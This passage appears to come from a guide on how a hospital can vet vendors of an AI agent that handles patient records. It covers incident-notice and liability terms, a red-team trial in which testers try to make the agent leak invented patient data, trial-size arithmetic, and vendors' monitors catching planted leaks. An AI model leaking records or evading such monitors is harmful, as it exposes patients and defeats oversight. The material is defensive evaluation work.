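| When will you tell us about an incident? | A promise of notice within three days, including faults found at other customers | Keep the agent away from live records |
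| Who pays if the agent causes harm? | A liability limit above the likely loss, and insurance that covers AI | Reduce the number of records the agent can reach, or don't buy it |

The hospital should also run its own trial. It could connect the agent to a copy of its system filled with invented patients, then pay security testers to try to make the agent leak the records. The hospital would see how the agent behaved with its own software without putting real patients at risk.

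The hospital can roughly estimate how large the trial should be. Suppose the agent would save the hospital $300,000 a year, and a serious leak would cost $10 million. If the hospital expects one serious attack a year, it breaks even when 3% of attacks succeed. The testers would need to make about 100 attempts without a leak to support a claim that the true rate is no higher than 3%. The 3% limit is based only on the hospital's finances, so concern for patients would justify a stricter limit and a longer trial.

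Alder may have a good reason to refuse some requests. A full report on how to defeat its safeguards could help attackers, so the hospital can reasonably accept a summary from an expert who has read it in confidence. Refusing to say which version an assessor tested, or to notify the hospital of incidents, is much harder to justify. If Alder still refuses, the hospital could restrict the agent to drafting letters that staff check before sending, with no access to outside networks, or decline to buy it.

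The hospital could also ask for proof from Birch, the rival that never installed the university's monitor. Suppose Birch funds no outside research but lets an assessor confirm that its own monitor catches 60 of 100 planted leaks in the version on sale. That is a poor score, but knowing it lets the hospital compensate by limiting what the agent can access. If Alder won't reveal its score, the hospital can't tell how much protection it needs when using Alder's agent.
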